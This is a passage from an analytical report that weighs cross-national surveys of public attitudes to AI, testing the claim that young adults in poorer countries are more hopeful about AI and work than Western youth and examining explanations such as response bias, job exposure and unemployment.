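Pew's youngest group was aged 18 to 34, almost the same range as the Youth AI Survey's. In high-income Canada, France, Singapore and Sweden, and in middle-income India, Indonesia and Malaysia, this group was more likely than older adults to fear that AI will take jobs.

India is one of the ten countries, so this result makes it harder to describe its young adults as especially hopeful about AI and work. It doesn't refute the July claim, though, because that claim compares young Indians with young people in the West, not with older Indians. Young adults can be gloomier than their parents in both India and Canada while young Indians remain more hopeful than young Canadians.

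Adult averages can stand in for young adults' views if the difference between young and old is similar everywhere. If *N* is the national percentage who expect job losses, *y* is the share of adults who are young, and *d* is how many points more pessimistic young adults are than older ones, then the percentage for young adults is

*N* + (1 − *y*) × *d*

If *d* is 10 points in both a poorer country, where half of adults are young, and a richer one, where a quarter are, the correction is 5 points in the poorer country and 7.5 in the richer one. The gap between their young adults is then only 2.5 points wider than the gap between all adults. But if *d* is 10 points in the poorer country and zero in the richer one, the gap between young adults is 5 points narrower. The US is closer to this second case, since Americans under 30 are about as likely as those aged 30 to 64 to expect job losses. Adult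 averages may therefore slightly overstate the contrast between young Indians and young Americans, but not by nearly enough to remove a gap as large as the one between Nigeria and the US.

Older people were still more likely than young people to be concerned about AI in daily life, according to АПН. But the recent growth in concern has come from the young, especially in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. Brazil is again the exception to what would otherwise be a rich-country trend. If young Brazilians can become more concerned about AI within a few years, young Kenyans could too, and a survey from March 2026 will not stay accurate for long.

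Across all 37 countries, a median of 37% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, and a median of 41% were equally concerned and excited. The median for the more concerned group was 34% the year before, according to Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025), but the rise may not reflect a change in opinion, because Pew surveyed a different set of countries.

### Gallup's results on feelings

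Five days after Pew's report, Gallup published early results from a survey that will cover about 140 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern across the first 37 countries, but that worry was high in Western countries. The survey is part of Gallup's World Poll, which interviews national probability samples, usually of about 1,000 people per country. Microsoft, which sells AI tools, is Gallup's partner on the AI questions.

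Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries. The exceptions were the US, Egypt and Palestine. In *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, Gault (2026) reports that Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, said the Netherlands, Canada, the UK, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all rank near the top for worry. Diego-Rosell called worry about AI a uniquely Western phenomenon, but said he had not yet seen results from Germany or France.

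"Uniquely" is too strong, because two of the three countries with mostly negative feelings are in the Middle East and North Africa. Diego-Rosell suggests that people there may be reacting partly to their wider circumstances, which is plausible for Palestine in particular. The pattern is still the best support for the July claim in any of these surveys, because Gallup asked people how they feel rather than asking them to predict the labour market.

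The contrast is one of degree, however. Positive feelings lead in all but three countries, so they presumably still lead in worried countries such as Canada and the UK. Worry about AI in the West doesn't mean that most British people dislike it.

Gallup's questions about AI's effects are harder to use because the results leave out people who have never heard of AI. In 25 countries, most adults who are aware of AI said it will improve their daily lives, and in 18 countries most said it will have a positive impact on their country. The median share of adults who knew that AI tools exist was 81%, but the share probably varies a great deal between rich and poor countries.

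Leaving out people who are unaware of AI can reverse a ranking. In a hypothetical poorer country, 60% of adults are aware of AI and 70% of those expect it to improve their lives, which is 42% of all adults. In a richer country, 95% are aware and 50% of those expect an improvement, which is 47.5% of all adults. The poorer country leads by 20 points among adults who are aware of AI but trails by 5.5 points among all adults.

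Both figures are correct. The first is better for checking the Youth AI Survey, because nearly all of that survey's respondents know what AI is. The second is better for judging a claim about young adults in poorer countries generally, and would show them to be somewhat less optimistic than the first does.

In Gallup's data, people who often use AI also trust it more and worry about it less. Diego-Rosell says Gallup can't tell whether using AI makes people comfortable with it or whether people who already trust it choose to use it. The answer doesn't matter for judging the July claim, because a sample with too many daily users will look too positive either way. In the Youth AI Survey, 64.4% of respondents use AI every day, compared with a median of 43% in Gallup's countries.

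In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho explain that a question that is easy and relevant in one country could confuse people in another, because awareness and use of AI vary so much. They also say that no standardised global data on people's views of AI existed before.

Once Gallup has finished, researchers could use its data to test the July claim much better than they can with any existing survey. Gallup's roughly 140 countries should include most of the ten countries in the claim, and researchers could look only at respondents aged 18 to 35. If a country sample of 1,000 included 500 people in that age group, the margin of error would be about 4.4 points before allowing for clustering. For random samples of the size the Youth AI Survey had in its main countries, the margin would average at least 7.5 points.

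### Surveys of people who are online

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 32 countries in 2026 for its annual AI Monitor. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness about AI are now nearly equal worldwide, and that the same people often feel both.

People also seem to be growing less positive about AI. In 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both 2025 and 2026, people became less likely to think that AI has more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos, 2026). Two-thirds (66%) expect products and services that use AI to profoundly change their daily lives in the next three to five years, though they may dread that change, and 54% say it has already happened. About half (49%) think AI's potential benefits for society outweigh its environmental costs.

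Worldwide averages like these can't show whether people in poorer countries are more hopeful. Ipsos's 2022 survey for the World Economic Forum found more optimism in emerging economies. But Ipsos mostly uses online panels, and in many middle-income countries its samples are more urban, educated and affluent than the population, a problem it shares with the Youth AI Survey.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a study led by the University of Melbourne with the consulting firm KPMG, partly addresses this problem. The researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries through online panels and found that people in emerging economies were more positive about AI than people in advanced ones. The gap remained after they controlled for age and education.

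Controlling for education means, roughly, comparing graduates with graduates and non-graduates with non-graduates. Suppose 70% of graduates and 60% of non-graduates in an emerging economy are positive about AI, compared with 50% and 40% in an advanced one. If graduates make up 70% of the first sample and 40% of the second, the overall figures are

0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 60% = 67%

0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 40% = 44%

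The raw gap is 23 points, but within each level of education it is 20 points. The other three points arise because the emerging economy's sample has more graduates.

This makes it harder to argue that poorer countries look hopeful only because their samples are young and educated. But a graduate who joins an online panel in Lagos may be more interested in technology than other Nigerian graduates, and controlling for age and education can't correct that. "Emerging economies" are also not the same as low- and middle-income countries. The International Monetary Fund, for example, counts Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as emerging, although both are rich.

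The British research company Public First found a similar divide in a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, described in GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* (2026). Just over a third of respondents counted AI development among their main worries for the next five years, more than chose immigration or energy security. People in advanced economies were generally the most pessimistic, and the US and Canada had the highest net share of people who thought AI would make society worse. Again, the question was about society, not the respondent's own prospects.

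### Where poorer countries worry more

The strongest evidence against the claim comes from the Gallup International Association, which is separate from the Gallup that runs the World Poll. Between October 2025 and January 2026, it asked 60,458 adults in 61 countries whether they worried that AI could replace their own jobs. According to The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions*, 36% were worried and 46% were not.

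The association reports a net score for each group, which is the percentage who are worried minus the percentage who are not. A positive score means more people are worried than not.

| Group | Net worry about losing one's own job to AI |
|---|---|
| Low-income economies | +7 |
| Middle-income economies | 0 |
| High-income economies | −20 |
| South Asia | +22 |
| Western Europe | −22 |
| India | +40 |
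| Sweden | −44 |

The poorer the group of countries, the more people worried about their own jobs, which is the reverse of what a reader of the July article would expect. The Philippines had the highest score, at +61, while Estonia, Sweden, Norway and Denmark were among the countries where people worried least. Younger people were somewhat more worried than older people, and women were somewhat more worried than men.

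Net scores make differences look larger than they are, because each person who switches sides lowers one count and raises the other. If everyone in both groups were either worried or not, scores of +7 and −20 would mean that 53.5% and 40% were worried, a gap of 13.5 points rather than 27. That is still a substantial gap in the opposite direction from the claim.

The samples are of mixed quality. Researchers used random probability sampling in 26 countries, quotas in 33 and neither in two, and 37 of the 61 surveys were online. In four countries they interviewed only people in cities. But better sampling would have to change the figures a great deal to reverse this result. Less educated people were more worried, so if the online samples in poorer countries had too many graduates, the survey probably understates worry there.

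The Pakistani results are another example of how a headline percentage can mislead when many respondents give no view. The Express Tribune reported in its summary line that only 13% of Pakistanis worried about AI replacing their work, but only 10% said they were not worried. Another 52% were not doing paid work, and nearly 26% could not or would not answer. Among Pakistanis who gave a view about their own job, 57% were worried.

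Pew and Gallup International can both be right, because one asked about jobs in the country and the other about the respondent's own job. People in richer countries may expect AI to destroy jobs but think their own job is fairly safe. In India, where the net score was +40, many people evidently feel that AI threatens their own jobs.

The July claim is about young people's own work prospects, so Gallup International's question is closer to it than Pew's. Someone can fear losing her job to AI and still expect AI to help her find a better one. The result is therefore consistent with young adults in poorer countries being more hopeful about opportunities, but it rules out the assumption that they must be less worried about work.

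GlobeScan, an international research company, found that 40% of Gen Z, the generation now in its teens and twenties, called the dangers of AI very serious in both the US and India in 2026. The figure was 39% in South Africa and only 13% in China.

On this question, young people in two middle-income countries were as alarmed as young Americans. The widest gap, 27 points, was between India and China, neither of which is rich. If GlobeScan had 200 Gen Z respondents in each country, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 10 points between the US and India, so their levels of alarm may not be exactly the same. The gap between India and China would be far larger than chance is likely to produce. It suggests that a country's own circumstances can matter more than whether it is rich or poor, and that an average for all middle-income countries depends heavily on how much weight China gets.

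### Surveys within Africa

International polls rarely cover most of the eight African countries in the Youth AI Survey. Nigeria is the best covered. In Pew's data, only about a quarter of adults in Nigeria (25%) and Ghana (27%) were more excited than concerned about AI. Both figures are more than twice the 11% among Americans under 30 in June 2026, although they include adults of all ages.

The 2024 African Youth Survey found that 51% of people aged 18 to 24 saw AI as a positive force and 38% feared it would do more harm than good. In the same year, Pew found that 19% of Americans aged 18 to 29 were more excited than concerned and 39% were more concerned than excited. Young Africans seem to have been more hopeful, but part of the difference comes from the answer options. Pew let people say they were equally excited and concerned, and most of the remaining Americans did. Only 11% of the young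 Africans chose neither side. The negative shares were almost the same in both surveys.

The African Youth Survey's face-to-face interviews also reached people who are offline, so its result helps show how far the Youth AI Survey's online form skews its findings. Opinion was much more divided in the African Youth Survey, with a bare majority in favour of AI and more than a third against, than in the Youth AI Survey, where "nearly 80%" expected AI to improve education. However, one question was about AI as a whole and the other about its most popular use. The African Youth Survey is also two years older, and AI tools and opinions have both changed since.

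South Africa shows the risk of generalizing about Africa. Many South Africans have never heard of AI, but nearly four in ten Gen Z South Africans call its dangers very serious. Young South Africans who know about AI may therefore view it more like young Americans than like young Nigerians.

### How the surveys compare

The last column of the table shows whether each survey supports the claim that young adults in poorer countries are more optimistic than their Western peers about what AI can do for their work and social lives. None of the results here is about social lives.

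| Survey | Sample | Question | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2026 (Lippert) | National samples, more than 50,000 people, 37 countries | Will AI lead to more or fewer jobs? | Partly. Richer countries are gloomier, but about jobs in general |
| Pew, 2026 (АПН) | Same | Are you more concerned or excited about AI in daily life? | Partly. Nigeria and Ghana fit, Brazil does not |
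| Gallup, 2026 (Gault) | National probability samples, 37 countries so far | Do you have positive or negative feelings about AI? | Yes for feelings in general, with Egypt and Palestine as exceptions |
| AI Monitor, 2026 (Ipsos) | Mostly online panels, 32 countries | Does AI make you excited or nervous? | The worldwide averages can't show it |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | Online panels, more than 48,000 people, 47 countries | Several on trust and attitudes | Yes for emerging economies, after controls for age and education |
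| Public First, 2026 (GZERO Media) | More than 18,000 people, 15 countries | Will AI make society better or worse? | Partly. Advanced economies are gloomier, but about society |
| Gallup International, 2025–26 (The Express Tribune) | Random samples in 26 countries, quotas in 33, neither in two; 60,458 adults | Do you worry that AI could replace your job? | No. People in poorer countries worry more |
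| GlobeScan, 2026 | Gen Z in several countries | How serious are the dangers of AI? | No. India and South Africa match the US |
| African Youth Survey, 2024 | Face-to-face interviews, ages 18 to 24 | Is AI a positive force, or will it do more harm than good? | Weakly. A narrow majority is positive, and there is no Western group |

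## Working out why answers differ between countries

People in India and South Africa sound more hopeful about AI than Americans even after allowing for differences in how people answer surveys, so probably much of the gap is real. The gap may come from the kinds of jobs people have, a shortage of jobs, unmet needs or a wish for change. The evidence for each is patchy, and some of it suggests the opposite.

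### Agreeing with everything

A response style is a tendency to answer in a certain way whatever the question is about. The best known is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with most statements, perhaps out of politeness or because agreeing takes less effort than thinking. Survey researchers usually find it more often among people with less schooling. If acquiescence is more common in one country than in another, people there will look more hopeful whenever they are asked whether they agree that AI is good.

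They will also look more worried whenever a survey asks them to agree that AI is bad. Researchers can therefore check for the habit by asking everyone about both a hopeful and a worried statement. Suppose a share *q* of people agree with every statement and everyone else answers truthfully. If *h* is the share of truthful people who are excited about AI and *w* is the share who are nervous, the survey will find

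excited = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *h*

nervous = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *w*

The difference between the two results is (1 − *q*) × (*h* − *w*). The habit raises both results and brings them closer together, but it can't change which is larger.

For its latest AI Monitor, Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April. It asked them whether products and services that use AI make them excited and, in a separate question, whether those products and services make them nervous.

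| Country | Excited | Nervous | Excited minus nervous |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 83% | 40% | +43 |
| India | 79% | 63% | +16 |
| South Africa | 68% | 53% | +15 |
| Japan | 47% | 31% | +16 |
| Germany | 37% | 41% | −4 |
| United States | 33% | 64% | −31 |
| Great Britain | 29% | 62% | −33 |

India is 32 points ahead of Japan on excitement about AI. The two countries are level when nervousness is subtracted from excitement, because Japanese respondents agreed less with both statements. India is still ahead of the US on this measure, since Indians were about as nervous as Americans and far more excited.

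At least 42% of the Indian respondents must have said they were both excited and nervous, because the two figures add up to 142%. Many of them may really have mixed feelings. Contradictory statements are a better test, and Ipsos asked about two that nearly contradict each other. In India, 67% agreed that they don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway, and 63% agreed that they trust the tools and so don't check their work. At least 30% must have agreed with both. In the US the figures were 49% and 23%, so possibly no one agreed with both.

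A few of those Indians may have had different tools in mind for each statement, but some probably agreed regardless of what the statement said. If 30% of Indian respondents agreed with everything, 70% of the others were excited, still more than twice the American figure of 33%. For the others to match the American figure, about 69% of Indian respondents would need to have agreed with everything, which is impossible because only 63% agreed that AI makes them nervous.

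Another Ipsos question asked people whether AI will make their job better, make it worse or leave it the same over the next three to five years, rather than whether they agreed with a statement. The share who answered "better" was 63% in India, 58% in South Africa, 30% in the US and 22% in Britain. This is the best evidence so far for the part of the July claim about work, although the Indian and South African samples were again more urban, educated or affluent than the population, and included adults of all ages.

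### Choosing the strongest option

Some people also tend to choose answers at the ends of a scale. Suppose 60% of people in each of two countries are concerned about who owns their data. In the first, 45% say "strongly concerned" and 15% "somewhat concerned". In the second, 20% say "strongly" and 40% "somewhat". A report that counts only strong concern will show a 25-point gap, even though the same share of people are concerned in both countries.

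This could affect the Youth AI Survey, which reported strong concern about data ownership for young men and women in the UK. Comparing men with women in one country is fairly safe if both use the scale in the same way, but comparing strong concern in the UK with strong concern in Uganda is riskier. Combining the "somewhat" and "strongly" answers would remove most of the problem.

The economists Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) faced the same difficulty in *Disruption without Dividend*, which combined two surveys about the tasks people do at work. One, mostly from richer countries, used detailed scales, while the other, from poorer countries, mostly used yes-or-no questions. They warn that a tendency towards extreme answers could make the results differ even where the work is the same. They therefore relied on questions about computer use, which had the same wording and answer options in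 both surveys. Nobody can do this with the Youth AI Survey and the Western polls, because they share no published attitude question.

### How the wording changes the answer

Gallup tested its questions for more than 140 countries by interviewing 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the UK in late 2025. Local interviewers asked them how they had understood each draft question and arrived at an answer. When asked whether AI made them feel more hopeful or more worried about the future, many refused to choose, according to Lau and Nugroho. An Indian participant said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried".

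A forced choice can make a moderate difference between countries look huge. If everyone in one country felt like this woman and everyone in another felt 30% hopeful and 70% worried, everyone in the first country would choose "hopeful" and no one in the second would. If Gallup asked about hope and worry separately, everyone in both countries might say yes to both, and the results would show no gap.

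Gallup chose separate yes-or-no questions about feelings such as happiness, sadness and worry. These let people report mixed feelings, but they also make it easy to say yes to everything. Gallup can at least count how many people say yes to opposite feelings, as in the Ipsos check.

The interviews turned up other problems:

- People mostly took "AI" to mean chatbots. An abstract definition confused them, so Gallup's final version lists common uses and names tools that are familiar in each country. This makes the question clearer, but people in different countries may end up judging different products.
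- Some people separated their own prospects from everyone else's. A British participant was not very worried personally but worried about jobs, especially for people early in their careers.
- Some separated the present from the future. One Indian participant thought AI might improve but said that for now it can ruin lives.
- People who use AI once a day felt very differently about it from people who use it many times a day, so Gallup split its "daily" category. The Youth AI Survey's daily users could include both kinds, in proportions that differ between countries.

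With about 12 people per country, these interviews can show that a question is confusing, but not how many points the wording adds or removes. To measure that, Gallup would have to randomly split a large sample in each country and give each half a different version of the question.

### Fewer jobs that AI could do

People in poorer countries may feel less threatened because AI can do less of the work there. Farming, building and market trading involve few tasks a chatbot can do, while office work involves many.

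In a study for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, Gmyrek and colleagues estimated how much work in 135 countries is exposed to generative AI. They used scores for nearly 30,000 tasks, based on Poland's official list of occupations, a survey of 1,640 workers, expert checks and an AI model. An occupation counts as exposed if generative AI could do enough of its tasks. If AI could do nearly all of them, the main risk is automation, where AI replaces the worker. If AI could do only some of them, it is more likely to help the worker, which economists call augmentation.

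| Group | Share of jobs exposed to generative AI |
|---|---|
| All workers, high-income countries | about 32% |
| All workers, low-income countries | about 15% |
| Graduates, high-income countries | 37.7% |
| Graduates, low-income countries | 32.5% |

Most of the difference between countries comes from automation. In low-income countries, less than 3% of working women and men are in jobs at high risk of automation, compared with 17% of women and 11% of men in high-income countries. The share of jobs that AI could help with varies much less between countries. Zimbabwe, one of the ten countries, has an overall exposure of 10% or less. The figures for poorer countries may be too high, because workers there do fewer analytical tasks than people with the same job title elsewhere.

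This could explain why people in rich countries are more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, as the Pew Research Center found. It could also help explain the mood of young Americans. Gmyrek and colleagues cite a US study in which employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by about 13% relative to less exposed peers. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) links young Americans' alarm to a more competitive job market, and mentions graduates at the University of Arizona booing Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

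The idea that low exposure to AI makes people in poorer countries feel safe doesn't fit what workers expect for their own jobs. Ipsos found that 58% of workers in India think AI is likely to replace their current job within five years, compared with 25% in the US and 14% in the Netherlands. Gallup International's survey of 61 countries also found more worry in poorer ones.

One possible reply is that online surveys in India mostly reach people with office jobs. According to the figures for graduates, a graduate in a low-income country is almost as exposed to AI as one in a rich country. We would then expect similar levels of worry in India and the US, but the level in India is more than twice as high.

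Singapore doesn't fit either. About a third of its workers have exposed jobs, as in Switzerland, yet 61% of Singaporeans are excited about AI.

For the Youth AI Survey, the figures for graduates matter more than those for all workers, because many of its educated respondents probably hope for the kind of office job that AI could change. Their country's low exposure to AI is weak evidence about their own prospects.

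### Few jobs to lose

Young people may also be hopeful because they have no good job to lose to AI. Afrobarometer found that an average of 45% of people aged 18 to 25 across 38 African countries say they are unemployed and looking for work. In rural areas, 66% of young people are neither working nor studying, compared with 45% in towns and cities.

AI could seem especially useful to young adults in poorer countries because it offers training. Afrobarometer's *World Youth Skills Day* (2026) reports what young respondents think keeps young people from getting jobs, apart from a weak economy. Between 26% and 27% named inadequate training, 19% to 20% named a lack of work experience, and 14% said that training doesn't match what employers need. A chatbot can teach someone bookkeeping or help them practise for an interview, but it can't give them work experience.

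Given a choice, 52% of Africans aged 18 to 35 would start their own business, while 25% would work for the government. AI can write advertisements and keep accounts for someone who runs a small shop alone and could never have paid another person to do that work. An accountant in London is more likely to see the same tool as a competitor.

This fits the Youth AI Survey's finding that respondents mostly use AI to learn. The pattern between countries is less clear. Tanzania and Zambia both had scores among the most positive in the survey, although we might expect more hope in Tanzania because interest in starting a business is stronger in East and West Africa (56% to 57%) than in Southern Africa (43%).

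Scarcity could just as easily make people afraid. Clerical jobs make up a large share of the good jobs in poorer countries, and in today's rich countries they helped women enter the workforce and gave many people a way into better work. Gmyrek and colleagues warn that AI could close this route before most people in poorer countries get to use it. These countries may feel the damage before the benefits, because the office workers at risk usually have internet access and AI could replace them quickly, while many workers whom AI could help are offline. In Mali, for example, 12% of jobs are exposed to AI, but only a tenth of the workers in those jobs have internet access.

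A 22-year-old in Kampala who has never had an office job could be hopeful because she can use AI to learn the work, or worried because AI may replace office workers before she is hired. Comparing young people with and without jobs in the same country would help show which reaction is more common.

### Knowing more about the risks

The Economics Observatory, a British website that explains economic research, describes a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries. Workers in more developed countries were less optimistic about AI's economic impact. The researchers suggest three reasons, which are hard to test. The first is that poorer countries may see AI as a way to modernise and make up for a lack of skills. The second is that generative AI mostly automates service work that is more common in rich countries. The third is that workers in rich countries know more about information technology and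 so see its dangers more clearly.

If the third reason is right, people who use AI more should worry more. This seems to hold when comparing countries, since people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future. Gallup has called this the "Paradox of the Worried West", as Gault reports. But among individuals in Gallup's data, frequent users worried less, and in the Youth AI Survey, daily users' extra worry was mostly about particular problems.

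This makes it unlikely that using AI makes Westerners gloomy. If it did, the heaviest users in Canada or Britain should be the gloomiest. People can also learn about AI's risks without using it, for example from the news, and none of these surveys measures how much AI news people follow.

### Whether people can afford pessimism

Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, argues that "pessimism is a privilege for those who can afford to despair". In *Why the Global South can't afford tech pessimism*, an interview with the development magazine D+C, she says that people judge AI by what they would have without it. A child whose parents never went to school may have nobody to help with homework, so a chatbot that is sometimes wrong is better than no help. A child in a richer family might compare the same chatbot with a private tutor and find it disappointing.

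Arora makes a similar argument about social life. The Taliban have shut Afghan women out of schools and public places, and she says these women can talk to a chatbot and learn from it. More than 60 countries make homosexuality a crime, and people there can ask an AI tool questions they could not safely ask their families. Americans are more likely to think about the relationships that AI could damage. Tangermann reports in *Désabusé et Méfiant* that about half of US adults told Pew that AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

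If unmet need were the main reason for hope, the gap between poorer and richer countries should be widest where help is most scarce. Ipsos asked people whether they would be comfortable with AI doing various tasks, including some that hardly anyone needs.

| Comfortable with AI mainly doing this | India | South Africa | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing illnesses from symptoms | 77% | 57% | 39% |
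| Writing film or TV scripts | 79% | 65% | 40% |
| Making political ads with realistic generated video | 73% | 56% | 27% |

Comfort with AI is higher in India than in the US by 38 points for diagnosis, 39 for scripts and 46 for political ads. South Africa's lead over the US is also smallest for diagnosis. India already has plenty of AI-generated political ads, so Indians' comfort with AI seems to be more general than Arora's argument suggests. However, the people Ipsos reaches in India are more likely than most Indians to have a doctor. A survey of villages without a clinic might find the pattern she describes.

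Arora also says that the most pessimistic people are often well-off. That may be true when comparing countries, but within countries, Ipsos found that people with higher incomes were the least nervous about AI and the most positive. Higher-income workers were also more likely to say AI had saved them time at work in the past year (70%, compared with 54% of low-income workers).

Critics of this kind of optimism object that a tool can help its users and still leave them dependent on a foreign company. People may rely on an American chatbot for teaching or health advice, and have no say if the company raises its price or withdraws it. Other people in poorer countries may do badly paid work labelling the data used to train it. Many respondents to the Youth AI Survey share these concerns, which counts against the idea that worrying about AI is a luxury for comfortable Westerners.

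Arora accepts much of this objection. She calls the concentration of power in a few companies the real problem and thinks countries urgently need to depend less on American technology. She praises Sarvam AI in India, which stores its data locally, and Lelapa AI, which builds tools for African languages. But she thinks governments should improve the tools and make them safer rather than restrict them, and she warns that people will go back to commercial products if the public ones are hard to use. Her own lab works with Google and Adobe, and critics may see this work as part of the dependence they object to.

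### General optimism or a wish for change

Hope about AI could be part of a more general optimism. In the 2026 African Youth Survey, 47% of people aged 18 to 24 said their country was moving in the right direction, up from 30% in 2024, across the eight countries covered in every round. The share who said this about their national economy rose from 26% to 45%, IT-Online reports. Interviewers spoke to 4,901 people in 16 countries in March 2026, the same month as the Youth AI Survey, so some of the AI survey's respondents probably shared this optimism.

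Zambia fits this explanation. Confidence in the country's direction rose by 32 points in two years, and its scores in the Youth AI Survey were among the most positive. Nigeria doesn't fit, because young Nigerians were among the most pessimistic in the African Youth Survey, yet Nigeria is one of the few countries where Pew found more people excited than concerned about AI. Young Kenyans are also pessimistic, with 70% saying Africa is moving in the wrong direction, but Kenyans who are online use AI heavily.

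Even after the figures improved, more than half of young people did not say that their country is on the right track. Ivor Ichikowitz, who founded the African Youth Survey, warns against mistaking their optimism for satisfaction and says they want jobs and cleaner government.

Ipsos suggests an explanation that might fit Nigeria better. It divides countries into those where people want to protect the status quo and those where they want to change it, and argues that many people see technology as a shortcut around a broken system. A young Nigerian who thinks jobs go to people with connections may welcome a tool that lets her find customers abroad, while a young Canadian whose parents have secure office jobs may see the same tool as a threat to a system that has worked for them.

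Ipsos's own data only weakly support the idea that people are hopeful about AI because they want to escape a rigged system. In the countries that are excited about AI, excitement goes together with the belief that AI will improve the national economy, but those two attitudes are nearly the same. The link between thinking that the economy is rigged and expecting AI to improve it was much weaker, though it should be strong if this explanation were right.

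People in some countries may be both more hopeful and more fearful simply because they expect AI to change more. In India, 84% think products and services that use AI will profoundly change their daily lives in the next three to five years, compared with 53% in the US. Among workers, 78% in India and 55% in the US think AI is likely to change how they do their job. Someone who expects a large change has more to hope for and more to fear. This would explain why Indians are more likely than Americans to expect AI to improve their job and also more likely to expect it to replace them. It doesn't explain why Indians are more hopeful than nervous while the opposite is true of Americans.

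Trust in government could affect that balance. Ipsos suggested in 2025 that people in some countries are less nervous about AI partly because they trust their government to regulate it responsibly. It described the US as an outlier with little trust and much nervousness. But Indians are about as nervous as Americans, even though Pew found that they are unusually likely to trust their own country to regulate AI. Perhaps trust makes people more willing to be excited without making them less afraid.

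### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these explanations could be true at once. A young woman in Lusaka could agree a little too readily with survey questions, have no office job to lose, use AI because she can't afford a tutor, and think her country is improving. Each of these might add a few points to Zambia's score.

General optimism and a wish for change are harder to combine as explanations. People who are happy with their country's direction should be more hopeful about AI than others in the same country if general optimism matters more, but less hopeful if a wish for change does. The two explanations could still hold in different countries, such as Zambia and Nigeria.

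| Explanation | Whom to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing readily | People who agree with opposite statements, and everyone else | The gap between countries shrinks without the first group |
| Fewer exposed jobs | People with the same occupation in rich and poor countries | They are about equally hopeful |
| Few jobs to lose | Unemployed and employed young people in one country | The unemployed are more hopeful |
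| Unmet needs | People with and without a doctor or tutor nearby | Those without are more hopeful, mainly about health or learning |
| General optimism | People who are happy and unhappy with their country's direction | The happy are more hopeful |
| Wish for change | The same people | The unhappy are more hopeful |

Gallup's World Poll could provide several of these comparisons, since it also asks people about their work and how they rate their lives. Researchers could measure the gap in hope between, say, Kenya and Canada, then compare only people with similar jobs, and then only those who also rate their lives similarly. If the gap fell from 30 points to 22 and then to 15, jobs and life ratings together would account for up to half of it. The share attributed to each would depend on which was considered first, because people with good jobs tend to rate their lives highly.

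The partners behind the Youth AI Survey could do some of this more cheaply in their second wave by adding two contradictory statements and a question about whether the country is moving in the right direction. They already seem to record people's occupations.
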